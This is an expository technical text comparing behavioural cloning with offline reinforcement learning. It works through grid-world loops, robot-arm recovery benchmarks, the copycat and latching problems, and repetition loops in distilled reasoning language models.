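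Some methods improve a cloned policy only once. They estimate how well the recorded behaviour does after each action, then shift the policy towards the better actions. Kumar and colleagues warn that this can combine the wrong parts of the recorded runs. If most runs turned left at (3,1), an action that leads there gets a low estimate, even though an agent that turned right there would do well.

An offline learner can also learn what to avoid from bad data. Kumar and colleagues recommend the clone itself as an easy source of such data. One runs the clone and adds its rollouts, including the failures, to the demonstrations. Suppose a clone steps up from (3,1), goes right to (5,2) and bumps there for a thousand steps. An offline learner trained with this rollout added will give "up" in (3,1) a value of 0 and keep to row 1.

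But these rollouts don't contain a way out of the loop. The only action recorded in (5,2) is "right", so a method that forbids unrecorded actions has to keep bumping too. A single recorded "down" would be enough, since it earns the reward of 1. Adding random actions to such rollouts therefore helps, because some rollouts will then leave the loop.

### Cloning and offline learning compared

*When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?* compares the two approaches in three 10×10 grid worlds with slippery floors, walls and lava. To reach the goal, the agent must pass through holes in the walls, and a wrong action at a hole takes it into the lava. The paper calls such cells *critical states*. One grid has one critical state per run, another has three, and in the third, the "cliff walk", every state is critical.

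Cloning did best when the expert's demonstrations came from the same starting states as the tests. When the starting states differed, two pessimistic methods did much better than cloning, and a clone with one step of improvement scored between them. In the grid with three critical states, the researchers also mixed in data from a random policy. The more random data they used, the larger the advantage of offline reinforcement learning over the cloning methods.

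The paper also tested a simulated robot arm that had to open a drawer, sometimes after clearing an obstruction, and take out an object. Each dataset contained 5,000 runs. The expert data came from a script and included only successful runs. The imperfect data came from a noisy version of the script, which opened and closed the drawers in about 40 to 50 per cent of its runs. The table shows success rates.

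| Task | Cloning, expert data | CQL, expert data | CQL after tuning, expert data | CQL, noisy data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer unobstructed | 33.2% | 22.8% | 51.9% | 92.4% |
| Another drawer in the way | 17.4% | 20.0% | 49.7% | 90.3% |
| An object in the way | 14.5% | 12.3% | 23.5% | 85.7% |

Every expert run succeeded, yet the clone failed at least two times out of three. Changing the method while keeping the expert data helped somewhat, but using the noisy data helped much more. The table doesn't include cloning on the noisy data, so it doesn't show how much that data would have helped cloning too.

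Other results were less one-sided. In a medium-sized maze with a four-legged robot, tuned CQL reached the target in 55.9 per cent of runs and the clone in 53.2 per cent. With demonstrations from many starting points, CQL reached it in 67.0 per cent and the clone in 55.2 per cent. In a larger maze with a fixed start, CQL never reached the target, while the clone reached it in 4.8 per cent of runs. On seven Atari games, CQL trained on half expert and half exploratory data beat a clone trained only on expert data in five, and lost in *Pong* and *Q\*bert*.

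CQL's performance depended heavily on tuning. The researchers tuned it by watching how its value estimates changed during training, which requires no rollouts. Without this tuning, CQL did worse than cloning on nine of the 11 robot tasks with expert data, although each result averages only three training runs and some of the differences are small.

The paper's theory gives two reasons to expect reinforcement learning to do better than cloning, but both have limits. If few states are critical, rewards can identify a good enough action in all the others, while a clone has to learn the expert's exact choice. But the proof assumes that the data cover every action in every state, so it doesn't apply to unvisited states. For noisy data, the paper derives a bound on the loss that grows with √H instead of H, where H is the number of steps in a run. With constants left out, √H exceeds the maximum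 possible loss of 1 for any run longer than one step, so the experiments are better evidence than this bound.

### Which method to use

The paper and the article by Kumar and colleagues lead to similar advice:

| Situation | Suggested method |
|---|---|
| Expert demonstrations, the same starting states in use, no known structure to exploit | Cloning, which is simpler and which nothing beats in the worst case |
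| Starting states will change, or only a few states are critical | Offline reinforcement learning |
| A long task for which noisy data are available or easy to record | Offline reinforcement learning on the noisy data |
| A mixture of complete good runs and bad ones | Filtered cloning may be enough |
| No complete good run, but useful pieces of several | Offline reinforcement learning |

The paper suggests two questions for a practitioner who can't measure how many states are critical. Do most states along a run have several good actions, or an easy way to recover from a bad one? Are the data noisy, or could simulated or disturbed runs be added? If the answer to either is yes, offline reinforcement learning is at least worth trying.

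In our basic grid the first answer is yes, because an agent that leaves row 1 can easily return. But the four recorded actions give an offline learner no information it could use in (3,2). A favourable environment helps such a learner only if the data also include some of the alternative actions.

Two works from 2026 are more cautious about offline reinforcement learning. *When Life Gives You BC, Make Q-functions* describes it as better suited to large datasets of mixed quality than to typical robot data, where successful demonstrations are easier to select. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends cloning as the first baseline in any offline study. If a more sophisticated method can't outperform cloning, the data may contain too little information for improvement, or the method may be overfitting its value estimates.

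### Unfamiliar states as the main obstacle

In *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2024) found that states missing from the data often limit the performance of offline reinforcement learning more than untried actions in recorded states, the problem research had concentrated on for years. They trained agents offline on six simulated tasks and then let them practise. Throughout, they measured how far each agent's actions were from a near-optimal expert's in the training states, in held-out recorded states, and in the states the agent itself reached.

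In many of the tasks, practice reduced the agent's error in the states it reached itself but hardly changed its error in the recorded states, where it had apparently already learned about as much as it could from offline training. The error in the states the agent reached was also the best predictor of its performance. A clone has the same weakness in the states it reaches itself, and using rewards in offline reinforcement learning isn't enough to remove it.

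Park and colleagues varied the amount of noise in an expert's recorded actions. Performance generally improved as the data covered more states, even though the actions got worse. They advise practitioners to prioritize coverage over action quality, particularly around states a good policy is likely to visit.

An agent's performance also depends on how it turns values into actions. One popular method clones the recorded actions but gives more weight to those with high values. Another adjusts the policy to increase the estimated value directly, with a penalty for straying from the data. Weighted cloning did no better than this second method in 15 of 16 comparisons. It can only choose recorded actions or actions between them, and with few recordings it may memorise all of them, good and bad.

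Park and colleagues also used the value estimates during rollouts, shifting each action slightly in the direction that most raised its estimated value before the agent took it. This takes one extra line of code and improved results on many of the eight tasks. The method relies on the value network being more accurate than the policy in unfamiliar states, which is not guaranteed.

Mao, Wang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with OOD State Correction and OOD Action Suppression* that offline agents can behave in uncontrolled ways once they leave their data. Their method trains the agent to move from such states towards recorded states with high values, and it made agents more robust to disturbances.

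*RAD* (2025) retrieves promising recorded states and uses them as targets. In one test, the researchers deleted every training run that entered the bottom right region of the environment, then started the agent there. They report that the retrieved targets helped it act in this unseen region. This test is similar to starting our agent in (3,2), except that the remaining training runs still covered the surrounding area.

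*Offline RL with Smooth OOD Generalization in Convex Hull and its Neighborhood* instead tries to make the value estimates more reliable near the data, within the convex hull of the recorded points (the region between them) and a margin around it. In our grid, the four recorded cells lie on a single line, so the hull contains no cell outside row 1. A wide enough margin could include row 2, but the estimates there would still be extrapolated from moves to the right.

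## Testing a cloned policy for gaps and loops

Recordings don't show what a policy does in the states they leave out. To find gaps and loops, we have to run the policy or, in a small world, trace its choices on a map. A full test has five steps:

1. Measure the policy's accuracy on demonstrations kept out of training.
2. Run it from its normal starting states and record how often it succeeds.
3. In a small world, work out where it leads from every state. In a large one, start more runs from disturbed states.
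4. Log revisited states and runs that reach the time limit.
5. Count how often the policy recovers after something goes wrong, separately from how often it succeeds.

### Accuracy on held-out demonstrations

Accuracy is the share of recorded states in which the policy picks the expert's action. It is best measured on whole demonstrations held out from training, because consecutive camera frames are nearly identical and a policy that has memorised one frame will probably get the next one right.

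Even then, a policy with a perfect score can have serious gaps. In the basic grid, held-out demonstrations never test the 20 cells outside row 1. Robot data often have the same weakness. *FLARE* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) points out that robot policies typically learn from failure-free demonstrations. If the held-out runs are also free of failures, accuracy can't measure how a policy responds to a missed grasp.

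The cost of small errors also depends on when they occur, so even a policy with 99 per cent accuracy may fail often.

A policy can still fail after its training loss has stopped falling. In *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, Cowling (2026) trained π0.5, a large model pretrained on data from many robots, to make a robot arm put a green ball in a basket. Cowling first trained only a small set of added weights, for enough steps that the loss had levelled off in a pilot. These policies succeeded in 4 of 110 runs. Training a much larger part of the model on the same demonstrations raised this to 130 of 200. Cowling has set aside 25 demonstrations to study later whether held-out loss predicts success.

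### Listing every loop in a small world

Suppose a network has learned row 1 of the basic grid correctly, and its most probable actions in all the cells are these:

```
row 5    v    <    >    >    >
row 4    >    v    ^    v    ^
row 3    ^    <    v    >    <
row 2    v    v    >    v    >
row 1    >    >    >    >    G
col      1    2    3    4    5
```

We can find every loop by labelling each cell with the place where its arrows end:

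1. Start in any cell without a label and follow the arrows, listing the cells in order.
2. Stop at the goal, at a cell that already has a label, or at a cell already on the current list.
3. At the goal, label the whole list "goal". At a labelled cell, give the whole list that cell's label. At a cell already on the list, the cells from its first appearance onwards form a new loop, so label the whole list with that loop.
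4. Repeat until every cell has a label.

From (2,5), the agent goes through (1,5), (1,4), (2,4), (2,3) and (1,3), and then returns to (1,4). The last four cells on the list form a loop, and the first two lead into it. The full result is:

| Where the arrows end | Starting cells that lead there |
|---|---|
| The goal | 9 |
| A loop through (1,4), (2,4), (2,3) and (1,3) | 6 |
| The wall at (5,5) | 5 |
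| A loop between (4,3) and (5,3) | 3 |
| The wall at (5,2) | 1 |

This policy has perfect accuracy on held-out demonstrations but loops from 15 of the 24 cells. The fraction of runs that loop may differ, because it depends on where the agent starts and how it slips. If the agent starts at (1,1) and slips once from row 1 into row 2, it lands in one of the first four cells of row 2, and all four lead back. It needs a second slip, such as a push to the right in (4,2), to enter a loop. It therefore helps to rank loops by the number of unintended moves needed to reach them from the expert's path. If the starting cell can change, however, the agent may begin inside a loop.

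On a slippery floor, or if the agent samples its actions, several arrows leave each cell and there may be no permanent loop. We can then calculate Fₜ(s), the probability of reaching the goal from s within t steps. F₀ is 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, the goal keeps its value of 1, and for every other cell

Fₜ(s) = Σₐ π(a|s) Fₜ₋₁(sₐ)

where sₐ is the cell that action a leads to. If chance affects the move, Fₜ₋₁(sₐ) becomes an average over the possible cells. Take the earlier policy that gives "right" a probability of 0.97 in every unvisited cell and each other action 0.01. From (5,2), it reaches the goal within 50 steps only about a third of the time, although it has no permanent loop.

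### Disturbed starts, revisits and time limits

A robot has too many states to list, so the tester must choose which to start from. *LIBERO-Plus* re-tests policies for a simulated robot arm after changing seven conditions, including the robot's starting position, the camera angle and the lighting. Such policies often score above 95 per cent on standard tests. The tester can increase one disturbance in small steps to find how far from the demonstrations the policy still works.

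Another test is to restart the policy from states in failed runs. In *LIBERO-RECOVER*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took a failed run of a bowl-stacking task, saved the simulator's state every 20 steps and restarted the policy from each saved state. The policy succeeded from the two states saved before the failure and from none of the later ones. This method locates the part of a run after which the policy can no longer finish the task.

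Exact states almost never repeat on a robot, so the tester has to round them in the log, for example to the nearest centimetre of gripper position. The tester also needs a measure of progress. Cowling divided the ball task into four stages: the arm starts moving, reaches the ball, carries it and delivers it. If the rounded state recurs several times while the stage stays the same, the robot is probably in a loop. Coarse rounding can make slow movement look like a loop, and with very fine rounding the tester will miss real loops. The same count can be used to monitor a robot in use.

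A run that reaches its time limit may be slow rather than stuck. The usual limits for LIBERO, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, are just above the length of the longest demonstration. *If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack* (2026) reports as few as 15 spare steps for the longest tasks, and doubles the limits in its experiments to leave time for recovery.

Repeating the test with several step limits helps to distinguish permanent loops from loops the policy can leave. If every remaining run is in a permanent loop, raising the limit adds no successes. If the policy has a 1 per cent chance of leaving its loop at each step, about 39 per cent of the stuck runs get out within 50 steps, 63 per cent within 100 and 87 per cent within 200.

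The test also needs checking, because a policy can solve some tasks without responding to its state. In MountainCar, a car has to build up momentum to climb a hill. Gavenski and Rodrigues recorded one run and replayed its actions from 100 different starts, ignoring the car's state. The average score was −104.87, better than the −110 that counts as solving the task. Success on such a test is weak evidence that a cloned policy can handle unfamiliar states.

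### Scoring recovery separately

If a share d of runs go wrong and the policy recovers in a share r of those, then

success rate = (1 − d) + d × r

Suppose policy A goes wrong in 5 per cent of runs and never recovers, while policy B goes wrong in half its runs and recovers in 90 per cent of those. Both succeed in 95 per cent of runs. If a new environment makes every run go wrong, A's success rate falls to zero and B's only to 90 per cent.

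The tester must decide in advance what counts as going wrong. In Cowling's task, we can use a first grasp that misses the ball. One of the policies was ACT, a network that predicts 100 actions at a time and has no pretraining on robot data. Cowling's counts imply the following success rates:

| Policy | After a first grasp on the ball | After a missed first grasp |
|---|---|---|
| ACT | 127 of 165 (77%) | 23 of 135 (17%) |
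| π0.5, larger part trained | 121 of 159 (76%) | 9 of 41 (22%) |

These figures combine policies trained on 12 to 200 demonstrations. Most of ACT's misses came from policies trained on 50 or fewer, so its recovery rate could be higher with more data.

Tests with only a few runs are unreliable. When Cowling tested the same trained policy twice on ten placements of the balls, the two results differed by 2 successes on average. With ten runs each, two policies have to differ by about six successes before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Detecting rare loops takes even more runs. If a tester sees no loops in n independent runs, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95 per cent confidence, which is about 7 per cent after 40 runs and 1 per cent after 300.

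### What each result indicates

| Result | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| Low accuracy, low success | Poor fit, too few demonstrations or missing information |
| Low accuracy, high success | Several actions work, and the expert varies among them |
| High accuracy, low success from normal starts | Small errors lead out of the data, or the test conditions differ from the recordings |
| High success from normal starts, low from disturbed ones | Gaps around the expert's path |
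| Many revisits without progress, and extra time doesn't help | A loop |
| Success keeps rising with extra time | A slow policy, or a loop that it sometimes leaves |
| Stuck in a state the demonstrations cover | A fault in the data or the fit, or a policy that copies its own past actions |

Cowling found a clear case of the last kind, a diffusion policy that never started moving in 106 of 110 runs. The operator had paused at the start of the demonstrations, typically for 2.8 seconds, so the policy had probably learned to stay still in the starting position. After Cowling cut the pauses from the recordings and retrained the policy, the arm failed to start in only 15 of 150 runs. ACT and π0.5 always started despite training on the uncut recordings, so the pause alone doesn't explain the failure.

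### New mazes and new starting cells

Gavenski and Rodrigues's mazes come from Labyrinth, a September 2025 benchmark that can change the walls, start and goal separately. Ten times as much training raised their cloned agent's success rate in new 5×5 mazes from 2 to 34 per cent, and the larger network raised it further to 53 per cent.

A new maze tests a different kind of gap from a new cell in a familiar maze. The agent sees a picture of the whole maze, so every state in a new maze is unvisited, including the first. In a familiar maze, only the agent's position may be new. The original, weaker agent had these results:

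| Test | Success |
|---|---|
| Training mazes | 37% |
| Training mazes with a new start | 40% |
| Training mazes with a new start and goal | 0% |
| New mazes with the usual start and goal | 2% |

The 40 per cent result doesn't show that the agent copes well with unvisited cells. All six imitation methods in the benchmark did 3 to 7 points better from new starts, perhaps because these were on average closer to the goal than the usual corner. Some may also have been on the recorded path, so separate results for starts on and off that path would show how well the agent copes with unvisited cells. Moving the goal as well changes the image the agent sees in every cell and the right action in many, and none of the six methods solved any 5×5 mazes in that test.

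A score of −4.00 in a 5×5 maze means about 1,000 steps without reaching the goal, because each step subtracts 0.1 divided by the number of tiles. In 4×4 mazes with a new start and goal, the clone succeeded 6 per cent of the time and scored −3.69 on average. If a success is worth about 1, failures averaged about −4, or 640 steps at 0.00625 each. The same calculation gives 360 steps for 3×3 mazes. All three step counts match a limit of 40 steps per tile.

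Both this limit and the looping are inferences, because the scores don't record where the agent went. An agent that sampled its actions could have wandered for 1,000 steps without entering a fixed loop. A log of its positions would confirm or rule out both inferences.

### Recovery from real failures

Liu and colleagues built LIBERO-Recover, a benchmark that tests recovery directly. Its 2,178 scenarios come from 130 simulated tasks, and each scenario starts where a robot policy had already failed. The researchers didn't stage these failures, but they shifted objects by up to 2 centimetres before each new attempt. A model sorted the failures into four levels of difficulty, and human reviewers checked its labels. The table shows how often one policy, OpenVLA-OFT, recovered in each of the benchmark's four groups of tasks.

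| Level | What the robot has to do | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Repeat the action, for example after missing an object that hasn't moved | 39–57% |
| 2 | Change the action, for example to grasp an object that has shifted | 12–42% |
| 3 | Restore an object first, for example a bowl it has knocked out of place | 9–25% |
| 4 | Clear away something else that now blocks the task | 0–9% |

On the standard tasks, the same policy succeeded 97.1 per cent of the time. Another policy, GR00T N1.5, fell from 86.5 per cent on the standard tasks to 17.8 per cent on recovery. In the largest group of tasks, none of the six policies tested recovered from a level 4 failure. Success didn't always decline with each level, as GR00T did better at level 2 than at level 1 in one group.

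These recovery rates don't estimate how often a policy recovers from its own mistakes in normal use. The scenarios combine failures from several policies, and half of the attempts start with the gripper closed, a difficulty the researchers added. Each attempt lasts at most 520 steps, the usual limit for the longest LIBERO tasks, so some attempts may have run out of time. All tests took place in simulation.

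Liu and colleagues describe several robots that kept repeating a failed action. One kept reaching for a packet of cream cheese and hitting the bowl next to it, without first moving the bowl aside. Another missed a bowl and then carried its empty gripper to the plate as if it held the bowl. They don't count how often this happened. A count would need to separate loops from useful retries, since repeating the action is the right response at level 1. One option is to count consecutive attempts at the same place, with the same approach, after the first retry has failed.

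### More demonstrations on a physical arm

Cowling's experiment tested how far more demonstrations reduce failures. Every policy faced the same ten placements of the green ball and two red ones, with a limit of 30 seconds. ACT's success rose sharply:

| Demonstrations | 12 | 25 | 50 | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successes in 40 runs | 1 | 11 | 18 | 37 | 35 |

The kind of failure also changed with the number of demonstrations. In a larger set of 60 runs, ACT trained on 12 demonstrations closed the gripper without ever catching the ball 47 times. With 25 or 50 demonstrations, it usually reached the ball but often lost it. With 100 or more, it reached the ball in 119 of 120 runs.

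The ten test placements were inside the area the demonstrations covered, so the improvement shows that more data can fill gaps within the expert's usual range, not that it helps with a ball outside that area. Cowling also used the same number of training steps for every dataset, so the policy trained on each example less often as the dataset grew. Too little training could explain the lack of improvement from 100 to 200 demonstrations.

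The arm never started in 282 of the 1,340 runs across all four kinds of policy. In another 259, the gripper closed at least once but never around the ball. We can't tell from the 259 how often a robot repeated the same miss, because a run with one attempt counts the same as a run with ten. The 282 figure is closer to a count of loops, because in those runs the policy kept commanding positions near the start for the full 30 seconds.

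### Chained skills

A policy can pass a test on every skill and still fail when it has to perform them in sequence. In *Cracking Mobile Manipulation*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a policy on demonstrations of single household skills and segments of longer tasks. In simulation, it succeeded 80 per cent of the time on single skills. They then added a language model to choose each next instruction and tested the system on 20 tasks with 2 to 15 parts each, where it completed 19 of 100 runs.

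Multiplying the success rates explains only part of the drop. If each part succeeded independently with probability 0.8, a task with k parts would succeed with probability 0.8ᵏ, which averages 41 per cent over the 20 tasks. Wang and colleagues traced each failure to the earliest error that the robot never corrected, and attributed 17 failures to planning, 21 to navigation or the robot's position, and 43 to handling objects. The planning failures came from the language model rather than the cloned policy. But even if perfect planning had turned all 17 into successes, the success rate would have been 36 per cent, still below 41.

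One likely cause is that each skill starts wherever the previous one left the robot. Wang and colleagues found that the robot often reached the right part of the room but stopped where the next grasp was difficult or impossible. *MobiAgent* (2026) lists a similar failure, in which one skill ends in an unfamiliar pose and causes the next to fail. The parts of the longer tasks may also have been harder than the single skills, which would explain some of the gap between 41 and 19.

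A tester can measure the effect of a hand-off between two skills by saving the final states from successful runs of the first skill and starting the second from them. If the second skill succeeds 80 per cent of the time from the expert's starting states but only 50 per cent from the saved ones, the hand-off lowers its success rate by 30 percentage points.

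## Loops in policies that read their own past output

A single camera image doesn't show how fast anything is moving, so a driving policy often receives its last few images along with the current one. Those images also show what the policy has just done. In expert recordings, the previous action usually predicts the next one very well, so a policy trained on them can learn to repeat its last action instead of responding to the scene. It can then get stuck even in places the demonstrations cover well. Language models, which read the text they have already written, can get stuck in a similar way.

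### The car that stays stopped

Suppose an expert brakes at a red light for 30 seconds and then drives for 30 seconds. At ten steps per second, the recording has 300 steps of "brake" followed by 300 of "throttle". A policy that always repeats the previous action is wrong only when the light turns green, so it is right in 598 of the 599 steps that have a previous action, or 99.8 per cent. A policy that obeys the light but misreads it 1 per cent of the time is right in 99 per cent of steps. If each policy's probabilities match its own error rate, the logarithmic loss is 0.012 for the first and 0.056 for the second, so training favours the policy that ignores the light.

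A policy that read the light perfectly would beat both. But once a network has learned to repeat the previous action, learning about the light can lower its loss by at most 0.012. If the light is only a few pixels wide, training may end before the network learns to use it.

When the policy drives the car, the previous action it reads is its own. The car is stationary, so the policy brakes, and at the next step the car is still stationary. If the policy samples its actions, it releases the brake with probability 1/599 per step. In that case the car waits a minute on average and is as likely to set off on red as on green.

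Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) call this the *copycat problem* in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*. They expect it when the expert's consecutive actions are strongly correlated and the policy can infer the previous action from its input. Even if the input doesn't list past actions, two successive images are often enough to show whether the car was braking.

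The copycat problem is partly a coverage problem if we count the history as part of the state. The expert sets off soon after the light changes, so the recordings contain very few steps with a green light and a stationary car. A clone that fails to set off then will soon have waited at a green light for longer than any expert ever did. Its input is now a sequence that the recordings don't contain, even though they contain images like each one in it. More recordings of the same kind don't make copying the previous action any less accurate, because they add departures and waiting in the same proportion.

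### The copycat experiments

Wen and colleagues trained clones on six simulated robot tasks. They hid the robots' velocities and gave each policy its last two observations. To measure copying, they trained a small network to predict a policy's next action from its previous nine actions alone. The clones were more predictable than the experts on every task, with prediction error about 3 times lower on HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, and nearly 40 times lower on Humanoid. Some HalfCheetah clones never started moving.

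One remedy adds a second network, trained to predict the previous action from the policy's internal features. The policy learns features that make this prediction difficult but keep the information the previous action shares with the correct current one. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, one version of this method had about ten times the error of a policy trained by ordinary behavioral cloning on held-out demonstrations. But it earned an average reward of 683, compared with 293 for the ordinary policy and 1,780 for the expert, so choosing between the two policies by held-out error would have picked the worse one.

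In *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction*, Chuang, Yang and colleagues (2022) studied the stopped car directly. They used 100 hours of recordings from CARLA, a driving simulator, in which the action hardly changed from one step to the next about 69 per cent of the time. They tested the clones on 25 routes in each of four kinds of weather, for a total of 100 runs. In dense traffic, a clone that saw only the current image completed 13 runs on average, and one that also saw six earlier images completed 34. The earlier images helped, but in many of the second clone's failures the car stopped for an obstacle and never set off again.

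Chuang and colleagues then trained one part of the network to predict only the change from the previous action to the current one. During a long wait the change is zero, so this part can't easily lower its loss by using the previous action. A second part combines the first part's features with the current image to choose the action. This policy completed 52 runs, compared with 43 for a clone trained with DAgger.

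### Telling copying from missing coverage

Chuang and colleagues also tested for copying by changing the history. At steps where the car was moving and the policy chose to keep driving, they replaced every earlier image with a copy of the current one, so that the car appeared to be stationary. The ordinary clone with history switched to stopping in 40.9 per cent of cases, although nothing in those scenes required a stop. The improved policy did so in 16.2 per cent.

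Some of these switches may instead have happened because the altered input was unfamiliar, since the recordings rarely show a stationary car on a clear road. A tester can run the opposite test on a policy that is already stuck by replacing its earlier images with those from a demonstration in which the car was moving through the same place. The tester then restores the original history and changes the scene.

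| Change to the stuck policy's input | If it is copying itself | If the scene is missing from the data |
|---|---|---|
| Same scene, history of a moving car | It usually drives on | It usually repeats the same wrong action |
| Same history, a familiar scene that calls for a different action | It usually repeats its last action | It usually acts correctly |

Both faults can occur together, so the tester should try several stuck states. The agent bumping into the wall at (5,2) in the grid is stuck only because of missing coverage. Its policy reads only the current cell, so changing its history could not affect its actions.

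### The latching effect

A clone can also lock onto a choice it first made at random. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) analyses this *latching effect* in tasks where the expert knows something the learner has to work out during the run.

Their toy problem can be described with five levers, one of which is correct throughout a run. The expert knows which one and usually pulls it, but sometimes pulls another at random. After each pull, a signal indicates "right" or "wrong", but it is sometimes false. The learner sees past pulls and signals, but no rewards.

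Suppose the expert pulls the correct lever 90 per cent of the time and the signal is false 20 per cent of the time. The learner has no information at first, so it picks a lever at random. Say it pulls lever 1, which is wrong, and the signal correctly indicates "wrong". We can work out what a perfect clone does next:

1. The signal alone makes lever 1 only a quarter as likely to be correct as each other lever, since 0.2/0.8 = 0.25.
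2. In the demonstrations, however, the expert made every pull. The expert pulls lever 1 with probability 0.9 if it is correct and 0.025 if it is not, so a pull of lever 1 multiplies its odds by 36.
3. The clone applies both factors. Since 36 × 0.25 = 9, it treats lever 1 as nine times as likely as each other lever, which gives it a probability of 9/13, or 69 per cent.
4. If it pulls lever 1 again and gets the same signal, the odds rise to 81 and the probability to 95 per cent.

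The clone therefore assigns a higher probability to lever 1 each time the signal indicates that the lever is wrong. This inference would be correct if the expert, rather than the clone, had pulled the lever.

Whether the clone ever leaves a wrong lever depends on how reliable the signal is. Each pull adds ln 36, or 3.58, to the log odds in favour of that lever. A signal that is false with probability e subtracts (1 − 2e) ln((1 − e)/e) on average. When e is 2 per cent, the signal subtracts 3.74, so the clone eventually leaves. When e is 3 per cent, it subtracts only 3.27, so the clone can stay forever. Latching is less likely with a less reliable expert, because the expert's pulls carry less information. If the expert errs 40 per cent of the time, each pull adds only 1.79, which is less than even a signal that is false 5 per cent of the time subtracts.

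Swamy and colleagues found such abrupt changes, or phase transitions, when they simulated the problem with many settings of the two error rates, running 100 trials of 2,000 steps for each. In one example where cloning failed, the learner kept repeating its first pull and was right only one time in five, the rate expected by chance.

Practice in the environment removes the error because the learner trains on histories that contain its own pulls. Its first pull is random, so it chooses the correct lever only one time in five. If the expert labels these histories, it usually gives the correct lever as the label, whichever one the learner pulled. A past pull is then no longer evidence of which lever is correct, and the factor of 36 disappears. With only the signal as evidence, the probability that lever 1 is correct falls to about 6 per cent after the first "wrong". In the simulations, a learner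 that reasoned this way matched the expert at every setting except when the signal was false exactly half the time and so carried no information.

The general proof assumes that the hidden fact stays the same during a run, that the history eventually reveals it, and that the learner can recover from its early mistakes. Under these conditions, methods that practise in the environment can match the expert's average reward in long runs. They can do this even without expert labels, by comparing their own rollouts with the demonstrations. For cloning, Swamy and colleagues can only bound the shortfall by the sum of all the cloned policy's errors, including the early ones, and they construct problems where the shortfall is that large.

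Swamy and colleagues also tested simulated robots that had to run at a hidden target speed. Giving the cloned policy its last five steps made it perform much worse, while DAgger's performance did not drop as sharply. In Wen and colleagues' experiments, history helped cloning on most tasks, as it did in CARLA. History supplies both missing information and a shortcut, so whether it helps overall depends on the task. Swamy and colleagues doubt that purely offline remedies can have strong guarantees, but the CARLA results show that such remedies can work well in practice.

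### Language models as cloned policies

For a language model, the state is the text so far and each action adds one token, a word or part of a word. Ordinary training on recorded text is therefore behavioural cloning. When the model generates text, its own earlier tokens replace the recorded ones in the state. *Train Where the Quantized Model Goes* (2026) describes the resulting mismatch, known as *exposure bias*, as a problem of contexts that training may not have covered.

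A language model's text grows with every token, so the full state never repeats exactly and the pigeonhole proof doesn't apply directly. The model still loops if it continues the same way after ten copies of a sentence as it did after nine. Pipis and colleagues report that such repetition became less severe as models grew and their training data improved. It returned with reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer.

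To measure it, they gave nine open models problems from AIME, a mathematics competition for school students, and sampled 20 responses per problem at each of six temperatures. The *temperature* controls how random the choice of token is. At 0 the model always takes the most probable token, and at 1 it samples from its unmodified probabilities. A response counted as looping if some sequence of 30 tokens appeared at least 20 times. These are some of the results at temperature 0:

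| Model | Looping responses |
|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B, distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 76% |
| Qwen 7B, distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 49% |
| Qwen 32B, distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 37% |
| OpenThinker3 1.5B, distilled from QwQ-32B | 30% |
| OpenThinker3 7B, distilled from QwQ-32B | 10% |
| QwQ-32B, the teacher of both OpenThinker3 models | 4% |

The numbers in the models' names give their sizes in billions of weights. *Distillation* means training a student model on a teacher model's output. A perfect copy of QwQ-32B would loop as rarely as QwQ-32B does, so the students' extra loops are evidence of errors in learning. Most models also looped more on harder problems. The smaller OpenThinker3 looped on 51 per cent of its hardest problems and 13 per cent of its easiest.

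Looping mostly disappeared at higher temperatures, but the student models still wrote longer answers than their teacher. Sampling lets a model escape from a loop but doesn't make the useful next step more likely.

A strict definition of looping helps exclude harmless repetition. When Pipis and colleagues counted any sequence of 10 tokens that appeared 10 times, the measured looping rate for the smaller OpenThinker3 rose from 30 to 84 per cent. Nearly all the extra cases they inspected were harmless, such as a formula the solution needed repeatedly.

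### What starts a text loop and what sustains it

Pipis and colleagues tested whether a teacher model would also loop when it continued its student's text. They took a problem on which the student, the smaller OpenThinker3, had looped, cut its answer just before the final loop, and generated five continuations from each model at temperature 0. All five of the student's looped and none of the teacher's did. They also sampled 50 continuations from each at temperature 0.7 and used GPT-5 to check for a key insight, which it found in 34 of the teacher's continuations and only 1 of the student's. The text was unfamiliar to the teacher too, so in this case the student's weaker ability to find the next step is a better explanation than missing coverage.

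The result was different on a second problem, where the student had already repeated the same mistake and calculations several times before the cut. All five of the teacher's continuations from that point at temperature 0 also looped. These are only two examples, but they suggest that repeated text can keep a model looping even if it would not have started the loop itself.

Pipis and colleagues reproduced this self-reinforcement in the star graph. When they replaced one training example in a thousand with a run that only went back and forth between the start and the root, the network's probability of going back rose towards 1 as a loop continued. Without those examples, the probability stayed roughly constant or fell.

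A perfect clone of the altered data would behave the same way. In an ordinary run, one lap from the root to the start and back has probability 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, while in a looping example it is certain. Each lap therefore multiplies the odds that the run is a looping example by about 4.8. Those odds start at 1 to 999, and after six laps the probability is over 90 per cent. The clone uses its own output as evidence about which kind of run it is in, which is the same inference that trapped the clone at lever 1.

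Some repetition comes from the network's learned probabilities rather than from copying its past choices. When the teacher in the star graph chose paths at random, the network's most probable option stayed the same between consecutive visits to the root 80 per cent of the time. Its second most probable option stayed the same 60 per cent of the time, even though the network never took that option at temperature 0. It could not have been copying a choice it never made, so copying cannot explain all of the preference. Pipis and colleagues then made the teacher slightly less likely to choose paths it had already tried. At temperature 0, a network trained on this teacher never repeated a path and always reached the goal.

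*Circular Reasoning* (Duan, Pang and colleagues, 2026) questions how much model size and distillation affect looping. Its benchmark, LoopBench, has 700 problems chosen to provoke loops, such as long division and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. One distilled 7B model looped on 62 per cent of them, but a distilled 8B model looped on only 15 per cent. The 8B, 14B and 32B Qwen3 models all looped on about 30 per cent. Duan and colleagues found no significant correlation between looping and either factor, and suspect that the cause is the way models generate text. However, these models also differ in their training data, and within the distilled Qwen family looping did fall with size, from 62 to 56 to 50 per cent.

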